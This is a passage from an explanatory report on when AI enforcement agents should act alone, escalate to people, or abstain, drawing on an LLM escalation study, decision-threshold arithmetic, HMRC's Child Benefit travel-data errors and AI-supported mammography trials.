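Many newer agents run on language models, which may decide whether to act or ask a person. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested how eight such models make that decision. The models predicted whether guests would keep a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. The researchers had records of what people actually decided in each case.

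After each prediction, the model chose whether to implement it or escalate it to a human. In most runs, the prompt included a hint about how reliable the prediction would be, for example that the lender had approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. By varying the hints, the researchers could estimate the accuracy at which each model escalated half of its cases, which they call the model's implicit threshold.

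| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate most cases even if it were certain to be right. Neither model size nor model family predicted the threshold. None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because nobody had told the models how to weigh mistakes against reviews. But an operator that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini and kept the same prompt would lower its threshold from 91% to 53%, and might notice only that reviewers received fewer cases.

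The models also misjudged their own accuracy. The researchers inferred each model's self-estimate from how often it escalated without a hint. Self-estimates averaged between 76% and 97% depending on the model, while actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. Models were overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but it underestimated itself by as much as 38 points on loans and overestimated itself by as much as 27 points on toxic comments. An agent like that could pass a calibration check on its overall record and still act far too readily in content moderation.

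The researchers then told two models that implementing a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating. The right confidence threshold for implementing an answer is therefore 1 − 1/4, or 75%. The table shows how often each model chose correctly between implementing and escalating.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62% | 65% |
| Costs stated | 64% | 76% |
| More reasoning | 62% | 73% |
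| Costs stated and more reasoning | 79% | 87% |

Stating the costs barely helped Qwen3.5-9B unless it could also reason at length. Even in the best condition, GPT-5-mini made the wrong choice in about one case in eight.

Further training worked better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on examples of reading the accuracy from the hint, multiplying the error rate by the cost ratio and comparing the result with the cost of escalating. The model then chose correctly almost every time, including on the film data, which was not in its training data. Without the hint, the model made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and its share of correct choices fell to about 84%. At the cost ratio of four, that share fell to between 48% and 68%.

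The near-perfect result is less impressive than it looks, because the hint supplies the probability and leaves only one multiplication and one comparison, which ordinary code can do without training. An operator would probably do better to use the model to estimate the probability and to keep the thresholds in code, where other people can read and change them. The trained model failed at estimating the probability, so that step would still need testing.

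The tasks had only two possible answers, and the costs were known. An answer counted as correct if it matched what people had decided, so a model that copied a lender's bad decision would be marked right. The models are also well behind the best ones of late 2026. Their thresholds are therefore a poor guide to a new agent, but an operator can cheaply repeat the method with whichever model it plans to use.

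### When the harms don't fit on one scale

Critics of these formulas object that nobody can measure a missed rent payment, a stolen pension and an hour of a reviewer's time in the same units. The UCSF chapter largely concedes this. It says that pain, missed treatment and money are usually difficult to reduce to one unit, and it presents the formulas to explain the reasoning, not for use with patients.

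Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From Pre-test and Post-test Probabilities to Medical Decision Making*, avoid much of the problem by starting from the probability *p* that a case is real. Acting is justified only if failing to act on a real case is at least (1 − *p*)/*p* times as bad as acting on a false one. Their example is a healthy woman with bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, who has about a 6% chance of developing them. Giving her antibiotics makes sense only if undertreatment is at least 16 times as bad as overtreatment. A doctor can ask whether it is for her health, antibiotic resistance and money separately, and doesn't need to combine the three answers if they agree.

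For an account that the payment platform's test marks, the ratio is about 11. Suspending these accounts is therefore justified only if leaving a fraudster active is about 11 times as bad as suspending an honest customer, or worse. That might be true of the money lost, if the average fraud is large, but not of the hardship caused, in which case the operator has to decide which matters more.

A range of estimates is also useful. Suppose people agree that *B* is 10, but their estimates of *H* range from 30 to 300. With the reviewer from the worked example, the thresholds change as follows.

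| Harm of a wrong suspension | Flag above | Act alone above |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.24 | 0.93 |
| 90 | 0.41 | 0.98 |
| 300 | 0.67 | 0.99 |

Even if people disagree tenfold about the harm, they would all abstain below 24% and flag between 67% and 93%. The platform's marked accounts, at 8%, and its top 400, at 75%, both fall within these ranges. The operator needs a decision from someone senior only for cases in the disputed ranges, and it can use the more cautious threshold until it has one.

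Some consequences call for a fixed prohibition. With any finite *H*, a high enough score will justify acting alone, however severe the sanction. But an agency may think software should never cut off a family's only income on its own, whatever the score, because the agency owes the family a chance to have a person hear its side first. Raising *H* can't guarantee this, because it only raises the score required. The agency can instead forbid the agent to take that action alone and use the formulas for everything else.

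Even people who think only about consequences have a reason to accept such prohibitions. If wrongly stopping a family's income is a thousand times as bad as stopping one overpayment is good, an agent should act alone only when it is at least 99.9% likely to be right. To check that an agent meets this threshold, investigators would have to examine about 3,000 randomly chosen cases above the cut-off and find no innocent families. Few agencies could do that, and an agency that can't has no good evidence that its agent is accurate enough to act alone.

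## Confirming a signal and choosing a response that can be undone

Few agents have strong enough evidence to suspend anyone on a single score. An operator can gather more evidence before acting or choose a response that does less harm when the agent is wrong. Screening programmes do both. They rarely treat people on the first positive result, because the first test has to be cheap and safe enough to give to everyone, and such a test usually flags many more healthy people than sick ones.

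### What a second check adds

The payment platform's test marks 10,890 accounts, of which 900 are fraudulent. Suppose the platform runs a second automated check on only those accounts, for example by comparing recent logins with the customer's usual devices and locations. The check is 90% sensitive and 95% specific, and its errors are independent of the first test's.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Share fraudulent |
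|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by the first test | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Also marked by the second check | 810 | 500 | 62% |
| Also confirmed by a human reviewer | 729 | 25 | 97% |

At 62%, the remaining accounts fall between the platform's thresholds of 41% and 98%, so the best response is now to send them to a reviewer. Reviewing the 1,310 accounts that both checks mark does about 3,700 units of net good, whereas reviewing all 10,890 marked accounts would have done about 47,700 units of net harm.

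The improvement comes from suspending an account only if both the second check and the human reviewer mark it. The check is no more accurate than the reviewer. The platform runs the check 10,890 times, so the whole gain disappears if each run costs more than about a third of a human review. The check also clears 90 real frauds, and the reviewer clears another 81.

A clear result on the second check divides the odds of fraud by about 9.5, which isn't always enough to close the case. An account with a 75% chance of being fraudulent drops to 24%, so the agent should abstain. An account that started at 98% drops only to 84%, which still justifies a review.

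### When both checks rely on the same faulty data

If the platform has the wrong home country on file for some honest customers, both checks will treat those customers' ordinary logins as foreign, so the second check will always repeat the first one's mistake.

| Share of the 9,990 honest accounts with the shared fault | Honest accounts that both checks mark | Share of doubly marked accounts that are fraudulent |
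|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 62% |
| 5% | 974 | 45% |
| 10% | 1,449 | 36% |
| 50% | 5,245 | 13% |
| All | 9,990 | 8% |

Human review is no longer worthwhile once the fault affects about 7% of the honest accounts that the first test marked. An ordinary accuracy test would probably miss the problem. Even at 10%, the fault affects only 999 of the platform's 999,000 honest accounts, so a vendor that measured the check on randomly chosen honest customers would still report a specificity of about 95%. The operator has to measure the check's specificity on the marked honest accounts instead.

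### MRI before biopsy

A raised PSA level used to lead straight to a biopsy, in which doctors take samples from across the prostate. Göteborg-2, a Swedish screening trial that began in 2015, tested whether doctors could use an MRI scan to decide who needs one. *Bi- or multiparametric MRI in a sequential screening program for prostate cancer* describes the design. In the reference group, every man with a raised PSA level had a biopsy whatever his scan showed. In the other two groups, only men with a suspicious scan had one, and doctors sampled only the suspicious area. Men with a very high PSA level were an exception, and doctors also took samples from across their prostates.

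*Targeted Prostate Biopsy* summarises the results for the trial's 17,980 men. Doctors found clinically insignificant cancer in 0.6% of men in the MRI groups and 1.2% of the reference group. They also found fewer significant cancers in the MRI groups, with a relative risk of 0.81, but the 95% interval ran from 0.60 to 1.1. The trial showed that scanning first reduces overdiagnosis, but it couldn't rule out that it also finds up to 40% fewer significant cancers. Men without a cancer diagnosis have another PSA test after two to eight years, which should catch some of any missed cancers.

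MRI reduced overdiagnosis as well as false alarms, presumably because harmless tumours are harder to see on a scan. An enforcement agent's second check could likewise look for danger, by testing whether money is about to leave an account rather than testing again whether the account breaks the rules. A check that only confirms the violation does not reduce needless enforcement.

The share of people a second test clears also depends on who is tested. According to *Cost-effectiveness of Prostate Cancer Screening Using Magnetic Resonance Imaging or Standard Biopsy*, 75% of men in the Göteborg-2 screening trial had a clear scan, compared with 30% in studies of patients doctors were already investigating. The UK committee's figures imply about two-thirds for screening. An operator that tries out a second check on accounts customers have complained about will therefore learn little about how many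 accounts the check would clear in a mass search.

### Watching instead of treating

Doctors can also respond to a confirmed cancer by monitoring it. The British ProtecT trial randomly assigned 1,643 men whose prostate cancers had been detected by PSA tests to monitoring, surgery or radiotherapy. *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance* gives the results after a median follow-up of 15 years.

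| | Monitoring | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 545 | 553 | 545 |
| Died of prostate cancer | 17 (3.1%) | 12 (2.2%) | 16 (2.9%) |
| Cancer spread to other parts of the body | 51 (9.4%) | 26 (4.7%) | 27 (5.0%) |
| Clinical progression | 25.9% | 10.5% | 11.0% |

The differences in deaths could easily be due to chance. The difference in spread is harder to attribute to chance, and a man whose cancer has spread is worse off even if he eventually dies of something else. More than a third of the men had intermediate- or high-risk cancers, for which doctors would now be less likely to recommend monitoring, and the trial began before MRI was routine. Since most of the monitored men eventually had surgery or radiotherapy, the trial compared immediate treatment with a policy of treating later if necessary.

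*Strategies adopted by men to deal with uncertainty and anxiety* explains that monitored men had a PSA test every three months for a year and then every six or twelve months. A 50% rise within a year, or a concern raised by the patient or a clinician, could lead doctors to reassess the cancer. Staff warned the men that a cancer might progress unnoticed until it was too late to cure, but many men avoided or postponed the side effects of surgery and radiotherapy. *Modelling the lifetime cost-effectiveness of radical prostatectomy, radiotherapy and active monitoring* reports that surgery damaged sexual function and continence more than monitoring did, and that radiotherapy did more damage to sexual and bowel function. The trial found no evidence that monitored men were more anxious or depressed.

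A gentler response can make detection worthwhile when a harsh one would not. If doctors monitored all the men whom PSA screening overdiagnoses, these men would still live with a cancer diagnosis and years of blood tests, but none would become incontinent from unnecessary treatment. The test's accuracy would not change. But monitoring makes screening worthwhile only if it catches dangerous cancers in time, and the ProtecT trial leaves some doubt that it does.

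A platform could monitor a suspicious account in the same way while leaving it open. It would need to decide in advance what triggers a suspension and when the monitoring ends, or it would accumulate a permanent list of suspects.

### A warning in place of a suspension

The threshold formula works for any sanction. Suppose warning a fraudulent account holder has an average benefit of 4 units, because some stop but many ignore the warning, and warning an honest customer does 5 units of harm. The threshold for a warning is then 5/9, or 0.56, compared with 0.90 for a suspension.

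| Probability of fraud | Value of a warning | Value of a suspension |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.5 | −40.0 |
| 62% | **0.6** | −28.0 |
| 75% | **1.8** | −15.0 |
| 90% | **3.1** | 0 |
| 95% | 3.6 | **5.0** |
| 99% | 3.9 | **9.0** |

The operator has to compare a warning and a suspension directly to choose between them. A suspension brings 6 more units of benefit than a warning if the account is fraudulent, and does 85 more units of harm if it isn't. It is therefore the better choice only when the probability of fraud is above 85/91, or about 0.93. Between 0.90 and 0.93, suspending the account is better than doing nothing but worse than sending a warning. A team that compares each sanction only with inaction will be too harsh in that range.

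Human review is still better than an automatic warning if the platform has enough reviewers. Warning all 1,310 doubly marked accounts would do about 740 units of net good, a fifth of what reviewing them would do. Warnings are more useful when an operator has too few reviewers, or when reviewers aren't sure enough to suspend an account.

The benefit of a warning also depends on the violation. A professional thief will ignore it or empty the account faster, but a claimant who forgot to report a pay rise will probably correct the record. If the claimant does, a warning achieves as much as stopping the payment would, so the harsher sanction isn't justified, however probable the violation is.

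An operator can escalate from a reminder to a warning to a suspension if the violation continues. If the person received the warning and continued, that is new evidence. The British tax authority's search for families who had moved abroad shows that an unanswered letter is much weaker evidence.

### How the tax authority moved its second check

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. It may have no contact with a parent between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday. Most families who move abroad lose their entitlement, but families often don't tell HMRC when they move. HMRC therefore began matching claimants against airline passenger records held by the Home office, the interior ministry. *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, reports the results.

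HMRC knew the records had gaps. Airlines send passenger details before departure, so the data include people who never boarded. The Home Office had advised that the records could start an enquiry but couldn't show on their own where someone lived.

In a 2024 pilot, HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants, and the Home Office identified 4,262 who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. HMRC removed 79 for reasons such as government work overseas. Experienced staff then checked payroll records for signs that the others still worked in Britain, and removed another 527. HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656, suspended their payments at once and asked for evidence. It found 61% of them ineligible.

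Payroll records are a good confirmatory check because they come from employers, so a cancelled flight doesn't affect them. But they can't clear parents who are self-employed or out of work. The Detail, a news site that helped expose the scheme's errors, reports in *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* that the self-employed and people on benefits make up most of the cases.

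HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025. The experienced staff it had planned to use weren't available, and it considered the payroll check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. A workshop of operational, analytical and policy staff moved the check to the end of the process. HMRC made no formal assessment of the risk.

John-Paul Marks, HMRC's chief executive, described the change to MPs as a way to streamline the process, according to the Treasury Committee's *Work of HM Revenue and Customs* (2026). The order of the checks mattered because HMRC suspended payments at the start, so a family that the last check cleared would already have gone without the money for weeks.

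Two other changes made matters worse. The Home Office matched five years of travel instead of one, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. As a result, some parents came under suspicion for absences before their child was born. And for travel to most European countries, parents received a 14-page letter with over 70 questions, which HMRC had never tested.

By October, HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* describes one, a woman who missed her flight because her child had a seizure at the departure gate. The matching was least accurate for Northern Ireland, where many people fly home to Dublin and cross the land border, leaving no record of their return. Of 826 claimants there, 744 were eligible, an error rate of 90%. Even a few dozen cases would reveal an error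 rate that high if someone counted them separately. An HMRC director told the Treasury Committee that the pilot had probably included only about 140 Northern Irish cases, perhaps too few to reveal the problem.

HMRC told the National Audit Office that staff, not an automated system, made each suspension. But the staff had little evidence beyond the travel match until the family replied.

In late October HMRC stopped opening enquiries and ran a simpler payroll check on the open cases. By mid-November it had used that check to restore payments to 5,327 families. HMRC also apologised, gave people more time and let them confirm by phone that they lived in Britain.

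### How many of the families were eligible

Marks told MPs in January 2026 that 71% of the families had proved eligible. The National Audit Office put the share at 59%. The table also includes the corrected monthly figures that Marks (2026) sent to the committee in September. All percentages are of the roughly 23,800 enquiries opened.

| Date and source | Eligible | Ineligible | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
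| End of December 2025, as first reported | 17,048 (71%) | 1,109 (5%) | 5,600 (24%) |
| End of December 2025, corrected | 12,800 (54%) | 1,000 (4%) | 10,000 (42%) |
| April 2026, National Audit Office | 14,156 (59%) | 9,010 (38%) | 628 (3%) |
| 27 July 2026 | 14,400 (61%) | 9,300 (39%) | 100 (under 1%) |

The dates alone can't explain the drop from 71% to 59%, because the number of eligible families should have risen as HMRC closed more cases. HMRC had counted some cases that it had assessed but never opened, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), which summarises a letter Marks sent in March. The 71% therefore included families who weren't among the 23,794. Without those cases, the share rose from 54% in December to about 60% in July.

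The choice of denominator can mislead even when the counts are right. Of the 13,800 cases closed by the end of December, 93% were eligible, because eligible families had a strong reason to reply quickly. Of the cases closed later, more than 80% were ineligible. An operator that judged its agent by the first cases to close would think the agent was far worse than it was.

The later findings are also less certain. HMRC ended the claims of people who didn't respond to its letters and calls, and Marks told MPs in January that HMRC treated them as having left the country. Most of them probably had, but a parent who was ill or had moved house might not have replied either. As people asked HMRC to reconsider, its count of ineligible claimants fell from 9,600 to 9,300.

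The National Audit Office's press summary gives a third figure, reporting that "over 8000" eligible claimants lost payments. This figure seems to leave out the 5,327 people whom the payroll check cleared, although HMRC had stopped their payments too.

HMRC found 38% of claimants ineligible in the rollout, compared with 54% in the pilot. The missing payroll check doesn't explain the difference, because both percentages include the people the check cleared, whether before or after an enquiry. (The pilot's 61% figure leaves them out.) HMRC thinks the rollout figure is lower because it let people confirm their eligibility by phone, and the longer travel period may also have contributed. The missing payroll check did lead HMRC to stop the payments of thousands of families it would otherwise never have contacted. Without the 5,327, about 49% of the enquiries would have found an ineligible claimant.

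### The savings and the relaunch

HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, less than half of the £128 million it had expected for the year. It had forecast savings of £366 million over five years, but Marks now expects savings below the roughly £350 million in the government's budget. By April 2026, HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people.

HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026. It now checks payroll records first, uses ferry and rail data as well as flights, and leaves out Northern Irish residents who travelled to Ireland. Families have a month to reply before HMRC suspends their payments, and another month before it decides whether to end the claim. HMRC capped new enquiries at 50 a week at first and raised this to about 100 in late April. This cautious phase has since ended, and HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries by 27 July. It found an ineligible claimant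 in almost half of the first 650 or so enquiries to close. If eligible families are again the first to reply, the final share of ineligible claimants will be higher. HMRC also wants to look further back in the travel records, this time excluding absences from before the claim began.

Giving families notice before suspending payments costs little. Child Benefit is £27.05 a week for a first child and £17.90 for each further one. Four more weeks of payments to 9,300 ineligible families with one or two children would cost between £1.0 million and £1.7 million, less than 3% of the £60 million saved, and HMRC can try to recover the money. According to an internal document obtained by The Detail, officials defended suspending payments first partly because it prompts people to get in touch. A letter giving the date of a future suspension would probably have much the same effect.

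### When an agent can't wait for confirmation

Some losses happen before a month's notice would end. A temporary hold can prevent them while someone checks the case. The usual threshold formula shows when a hold is worthwhile, with *B* as the loss it prevents during the check and *H* as the harm of holding an innocent person's money for that long.

Suppose again that half the money is at risk during a review, so a hold on a fraudulent account is worth 5 units. If blocking outgoing transfers for a day does 1 unit of harm to an honest customer, the threshold is 1/6, or 17%. The platform should hold transfers from the 1,310 doubly marked accounts, of which 62% are fraudulent, but not from all 10,890 marked accounts, of which 8% are. If the hold lasts three weeks and makes customers miss their rent, the harm might be 45 units, which raises the threshold to 90%.

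Child Benefit is a much weaker case for a hold. Suspending first saves HMRC only the payments it would have made during the enquiry. If withholding those payments from an eligible family does as much harm as making them to an ineligible one, the threshold is 50%. HMRC took the pilot's 61% as support for suspending at once, which is defensible on that assumption, but the 38% found in the rollout is well below the threshold. The real threshold is probably higher than 50%, because HMRC can recover some overpayments.

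An agent therefore needs to act before confirming a signal only if the loss would be fast and hard to recover, as when someone is emptying a stolen account. Messaging the account holder first could make things worse, because the thief may receive the message. The agent can instead block the transfer and contact the customer on a phone number that was on file before the suspicious login.

The hold should cover as little as possible. Blocking transfers to new recipients stops most thefts from a stolen account and still lets the customer receive wages and pay rent as usual. The operator should tell the customer immediately what it has blocked and how to release it. The operator can release a payment in seconds but may never fully withdraw a report to a credit agency or an employer, so it should not share its suspicion with others until someone has confirmed it.

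A hold also needs an expiry date. HMRC couldn't tell the National Audit Office how long it took on average to restore payments. By the end of December it had completed 93% of the enquiries that found a family eligible, so about 1,000 eligible families still had open cases at least two months after their payments stopped. If a hold lapses automatically unless a named person renews it and records why, the operator bears the consequences of its backlog. Some thieves will try to wait for the hold to expire, so the person renewing it needs to be able to act quickly when there is new evidence.

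Holding a payment isn't fully reversible, even if the operator later repays everything it withheld. HMRC repaid eligible families in full, but they had still gone weeks without the money. It paid little compensation, but this is weak evidence that few families suffered, because they had to show financial loss or distress to get any. An operator could instead automatically pay a fixed sum for each day of a mistaken hold, which would also give it a reason to keep holds short.

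## Which decisions the AI may take alone

An agent that may not suspend anyone by itself can still decide a lot, including which cases no person ever sees. In studies that tested this division of labour in breast screening, AI has decided how many radiologists look at a scan, and even whether any do, but radiologists have always decided whom to recall.

European programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. PRAIM in Germany, MASAI in Sweden and AITIC in Spain gave AI increasing control over this work.

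| Study | What the AI decided by itself | What radiologists did |
|---|---|---|
| PRAIM | Nothing | Two read every scan |
| MASAI | Whether one or two radiologists read a scan | At least one read every scan |
| AITIC | That 64% of scans were normal | Two read each of the other scans |

### A label and an alert in Germany

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues) reports the results of PRAIM, which covered 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. The software tagged 57% of the scans as "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. If a radiologist cleared a scan that the software had rated highly suspicious, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and rejected just over half. The alerts they accepted led to 204 cancer diagnoses,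 about one for every 11 alerts shown.

In PRAIM, after statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same share of women. But PRAIM wasn't a randomised trial. Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI, and the scans they used it on were more often ones it had tagged normal. Before the adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 with AI and 6.0 without it, and the AI group had more recalls, so the result depends heavily on the adjustment being right.

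Radiologists still read the scans tagged normal. In the AI group, they recalled 1,905 women whose scans had this tag, and 20 of them had cancer. If nobody had read those scans, screening would have missed the 20 cancers and spared the other 1,885 women a false alarm. Eisemann and colleagues estimated that if radiologists read none of the scans tagged normal, screening would still find 16.7% more cancers than ordinary double reading, with 15% fewer recalls.

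### Fewer readers in Sweden

The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. Its software, Transpara, scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). The final results add interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after a clear result and before the next screening round, or within two years (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*).

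| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance that the AI-supported method would pass if its interval cancer rate was at most 20% higher than the standard method's. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the method passed. Radiologists are therefore unlikely to miss many more cancers when they do 44% fewer readings with AI support, but MASAI doesn't establish that they miss fewer. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the 12% as a proven reduction, but the difference, 82 women against 93,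 could easily be due to chance.

The rise in sensitivity may partly reflect overdiagnosis, which is the detection of cancers that would otherwise never have appeared. Cancers found at screening and interval cancers together numbered 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group, although randomisation should have made the groups nearly identical. Apart from any difference due to chance, the 65 additional cancers would have appeared later or never, and sensitivity counts both kinds as successes. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive type of in situ cancer (abnormal cells that haven't spread into surrounding tissue), which is reassuring, but only later screening rounds can show how many of the 65 were overdiagnosed.

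At least one radiologist read every woman's scans in MASAI, so Gommers says the study doesn't support replacing radiologists with AI. The trial used only one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and most of its radiologists were experienced.

### Clearing scans that nobody reads

AITIC used the same software as MASAI, but no radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 7, which one radiologist read in MASAI. Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues ran the trial in Córdoba from March 2022 to January 2024 and published it as *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026). They put the scans of 31,301 women through two procedures. In the standard one, two radiologists read every scan without AI. In the other, the software classified scans scored 1 to 7 as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. The counts below come from OncoDaily's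 *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*.

| | Standard | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scans that no radiologist read | 0 | 19,917 |
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 (6.3 per 1,000) | 228 (7.3 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Share of recalls that found cancer | 13.2% | 13.2% |

The AI procedure reduced the workload by 63.6% and raised detection by 15.2%. But it failed the researchers' test for recalls, which rose by 14.8% when the limit was 5%. Even the low end of the 95% interval, a 9.0% increase, was above that limit.

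The automatic clearing can't have caused the increase, because the AI procedure recalled nobody from the unread group. The extra recalls must have come from the other third of the scans, which radiologists read knowing that the software had rated them at least somewhat suspicious. The increase also occurred only with ordinary mammography, while recalls and detection hardly changed with tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a layered image.

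The AI procedure recalled about 220 more women and found 30 more cancers, so the additional recalls found cancer about as often as the usual ones. Someone who accepts the existing ratio of recalls to cancers found has little reason to object to the additional recalls, unless many of the 30 cancers were harmless. Some may have been, since the AI procedure found 35% more in situ cancers but only 10% more invasive ones.

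### What the paired design cannot show

The trial applied both procedures to the same scans, which is called a paired design. Differences between two groups of women therefore can't distort the comparison, so a trial of 31,301 women can detect fairly small effects. The two procedures together found 252 cancers.

| Found by | Cancers |
|---|---|
| Both procedures | 174 |
| Only the standard procedure | 24 |
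| Only the AI procedure | 54 |

Of the 24 cancers that the AI procedure missed, the software had cleared 11 without a human reading. Radiologists working with the software had read and cleared the other 13.

Eleven missed cancers among 19,917 unread scans is about 1 in 1,800, but this is a minimum, because the trial did not detect cancers in scans that both the software and the standard readers cleared. Those cancers are also missing from the total of 252, so the AI procedure's apparent detection rate of 90% (228 of 252) overstates the share of all cancers it found. In MASAI, where the total includes interval cancers, the corresponding figure was 80.5%.

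Following the women for two more years would show which cancers both procedures missed, but not what the AI procedure would miss if a hospital used it alone. The standard readers found many of the cancers that the AI procedure missed, so these never became interval cancers. MASAI could measure what its own method missed because each woman had only one procedure. Automatic clearing needs a randomised trial of the same kind.

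An operator who tests an agent and human reviewers on the same cases can miss errors that both make. If both overlook a new type of fraud, they will agree with each other and both look accurate.

Elías-Cabot and colleagues also want automated checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the AI in place before hospitals leave scans unread, according to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*. A radiologist will usually notice that a scan is blurred, but nobody will notice if the scan goes unread. An enforcement agent that closes cases needs a similar check for missing or outdated records.

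### Why the AI doesn't recall women by itself

Because few women have cancer, the same software can be reliable when it clears women even if it is unreliable when it flags them. In AITIC, the two procedures found about 8 cancers per 1,000 women, but the known rate among the women the software cleared was 0.6 per 1,000.

Letting the AI recall women on its own is much more doubtful. MASAI's software labelled the most suspicious 1% or so of scans as extra-high risk, and radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was obviously false. They recalled only 38.9% of them. Recalling all 655 automatically would have added about 400 recalls to the AI group's 1,110. In an interim analysis of MASAI described in The Hospitalist, radiologists recalled 189 of 490 such women and found cancer in 136 (72%). If the software had recalled all 490, the 136 women known to have cancer would have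 been 28% of those recalled.

This is about the same as for the trial's recalls overall, so automatic recall at the very top of the scale wouldn't be absurd, but it would be wasteful, because a short look by a radiologist spared 301 women a recall.

Automatic recall would be much less precise at lower scores. In a British study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, AI picked out 1,345 scans for an additional human review. Radiologists recalled 55 of the women and found 11 cancers, a positive predictive value of 20%. Recalling all 1,345 automatically would have given a positive predictive value of 0.8%, based on known cancers. Reviewing most of these scans took no longer than a routine reading, which averages about a minute.

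AI can replace one of the two readers without changing who makes the final decision. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* tested this on 45,602 cases from two centres, with arbitration to settle disagreements, and found sensitivity and specificity no worse than with two human readers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, AI as the only first reader found about as many cancers as two radiologists. Two radiologists still discussed the marked scans before anyone was recalled.

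The two errors also have different consequences. A woman who has needless surgery can't undo it, whereas a woman whom the AI wrongly clears is in much the same position as if she had not attended. She may be falsely reassured, but she can still see a doctor about symptoms, and the programme will invite her again.

### Should an enforcement agent close cases by itself?

Enforcement can copy this arrangement for cases that come from the agent's own search. It mostly does already, since a payment system that allows a purchase has cleared it without human review. It is harder to decide whether software should also close cases that an earlier test has flagged.

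On the payment platform, the first test marks 10,890 accounts, and the second automated check clears 9,580 of them. Closing those cases automatically would cut the reviewers' queue by 88%, but 90 of the closed cases, just under 1%, would be fraudulent. That is ten times the rate on the platform as a whole but far below the 41% at which a review becomes worthwhile, so the platform should close these cases automatically.

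Automatic closing is harder to justify when someone has reported a violation. If a user reports threats and the agent closes the report without human review, it has decided against that user. A woman wrongly cleared by AI in breast screening suffers from the mistake herself, but a wrongly cleared harasser benefits from it while the victim suffers.

People who file reports are also like patients who report symptoms. In MASAI, radiologists recalled 169 women in the AI group because the women had reported symptoms, about 15% of all recalls in that group. Software that analyzes only the scan would not take those symptoms into account. An agent can sort user reports by urgency, but a person should read any report of serious harm before the operator rejects it.

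Fraudsters will also learn which cases the agent closes. A thief who discovers that it ignores transfers under £200 will make many transfers of £190. A thief whom the agent wrongly clears will not complain, as someone it wrongly sanctions might. The operator should send a random sample of the closed cases to investigators, who can find what the agent misses. The sample also means no kind of transfer is completely safe for a thief.

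### When the agent should act first

Fast payment fraud reverses the arrangement because nobody can undo a transfer once it is allowed. Blocking the transfer is therefore the cautious choice, and a temporary hold is justified for the same reason.

Suppose a customer's account starts to send £2,000 to a new recipient. If the transfer is a theft, blocking it saves £2,000. If it is genuine, the customer spends a few minutes confirming it, and that time might be worth £10. The threshold for blocking is therefore a theft probability of 10/2,010, or about 0.5%. The bank could reasonably block almost 200 genuine transfers to stop one theft, provided that confirming is that easy.

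Closing the account or adding the customer's name to a fraud database can still wait for a person to review the case, because neither step prevents any loss that the block doesn't already prevent. The agent can also release the transfer by itself once the customer confirms it, so many of these cases will need no reviewer.

### Michigan's automatic findings of fraud

Michigan let a computer penalize people in cases that could easily have waited for human review. From October 2013 to August 2015, its Unemployment Insurance Agency used a $47 million system called MiDAS to look for fraud by people claiming unemployment benefits. In many cases, MiDAS also determined that claimants had committed fraud and imposed the penalty, with no human decision.

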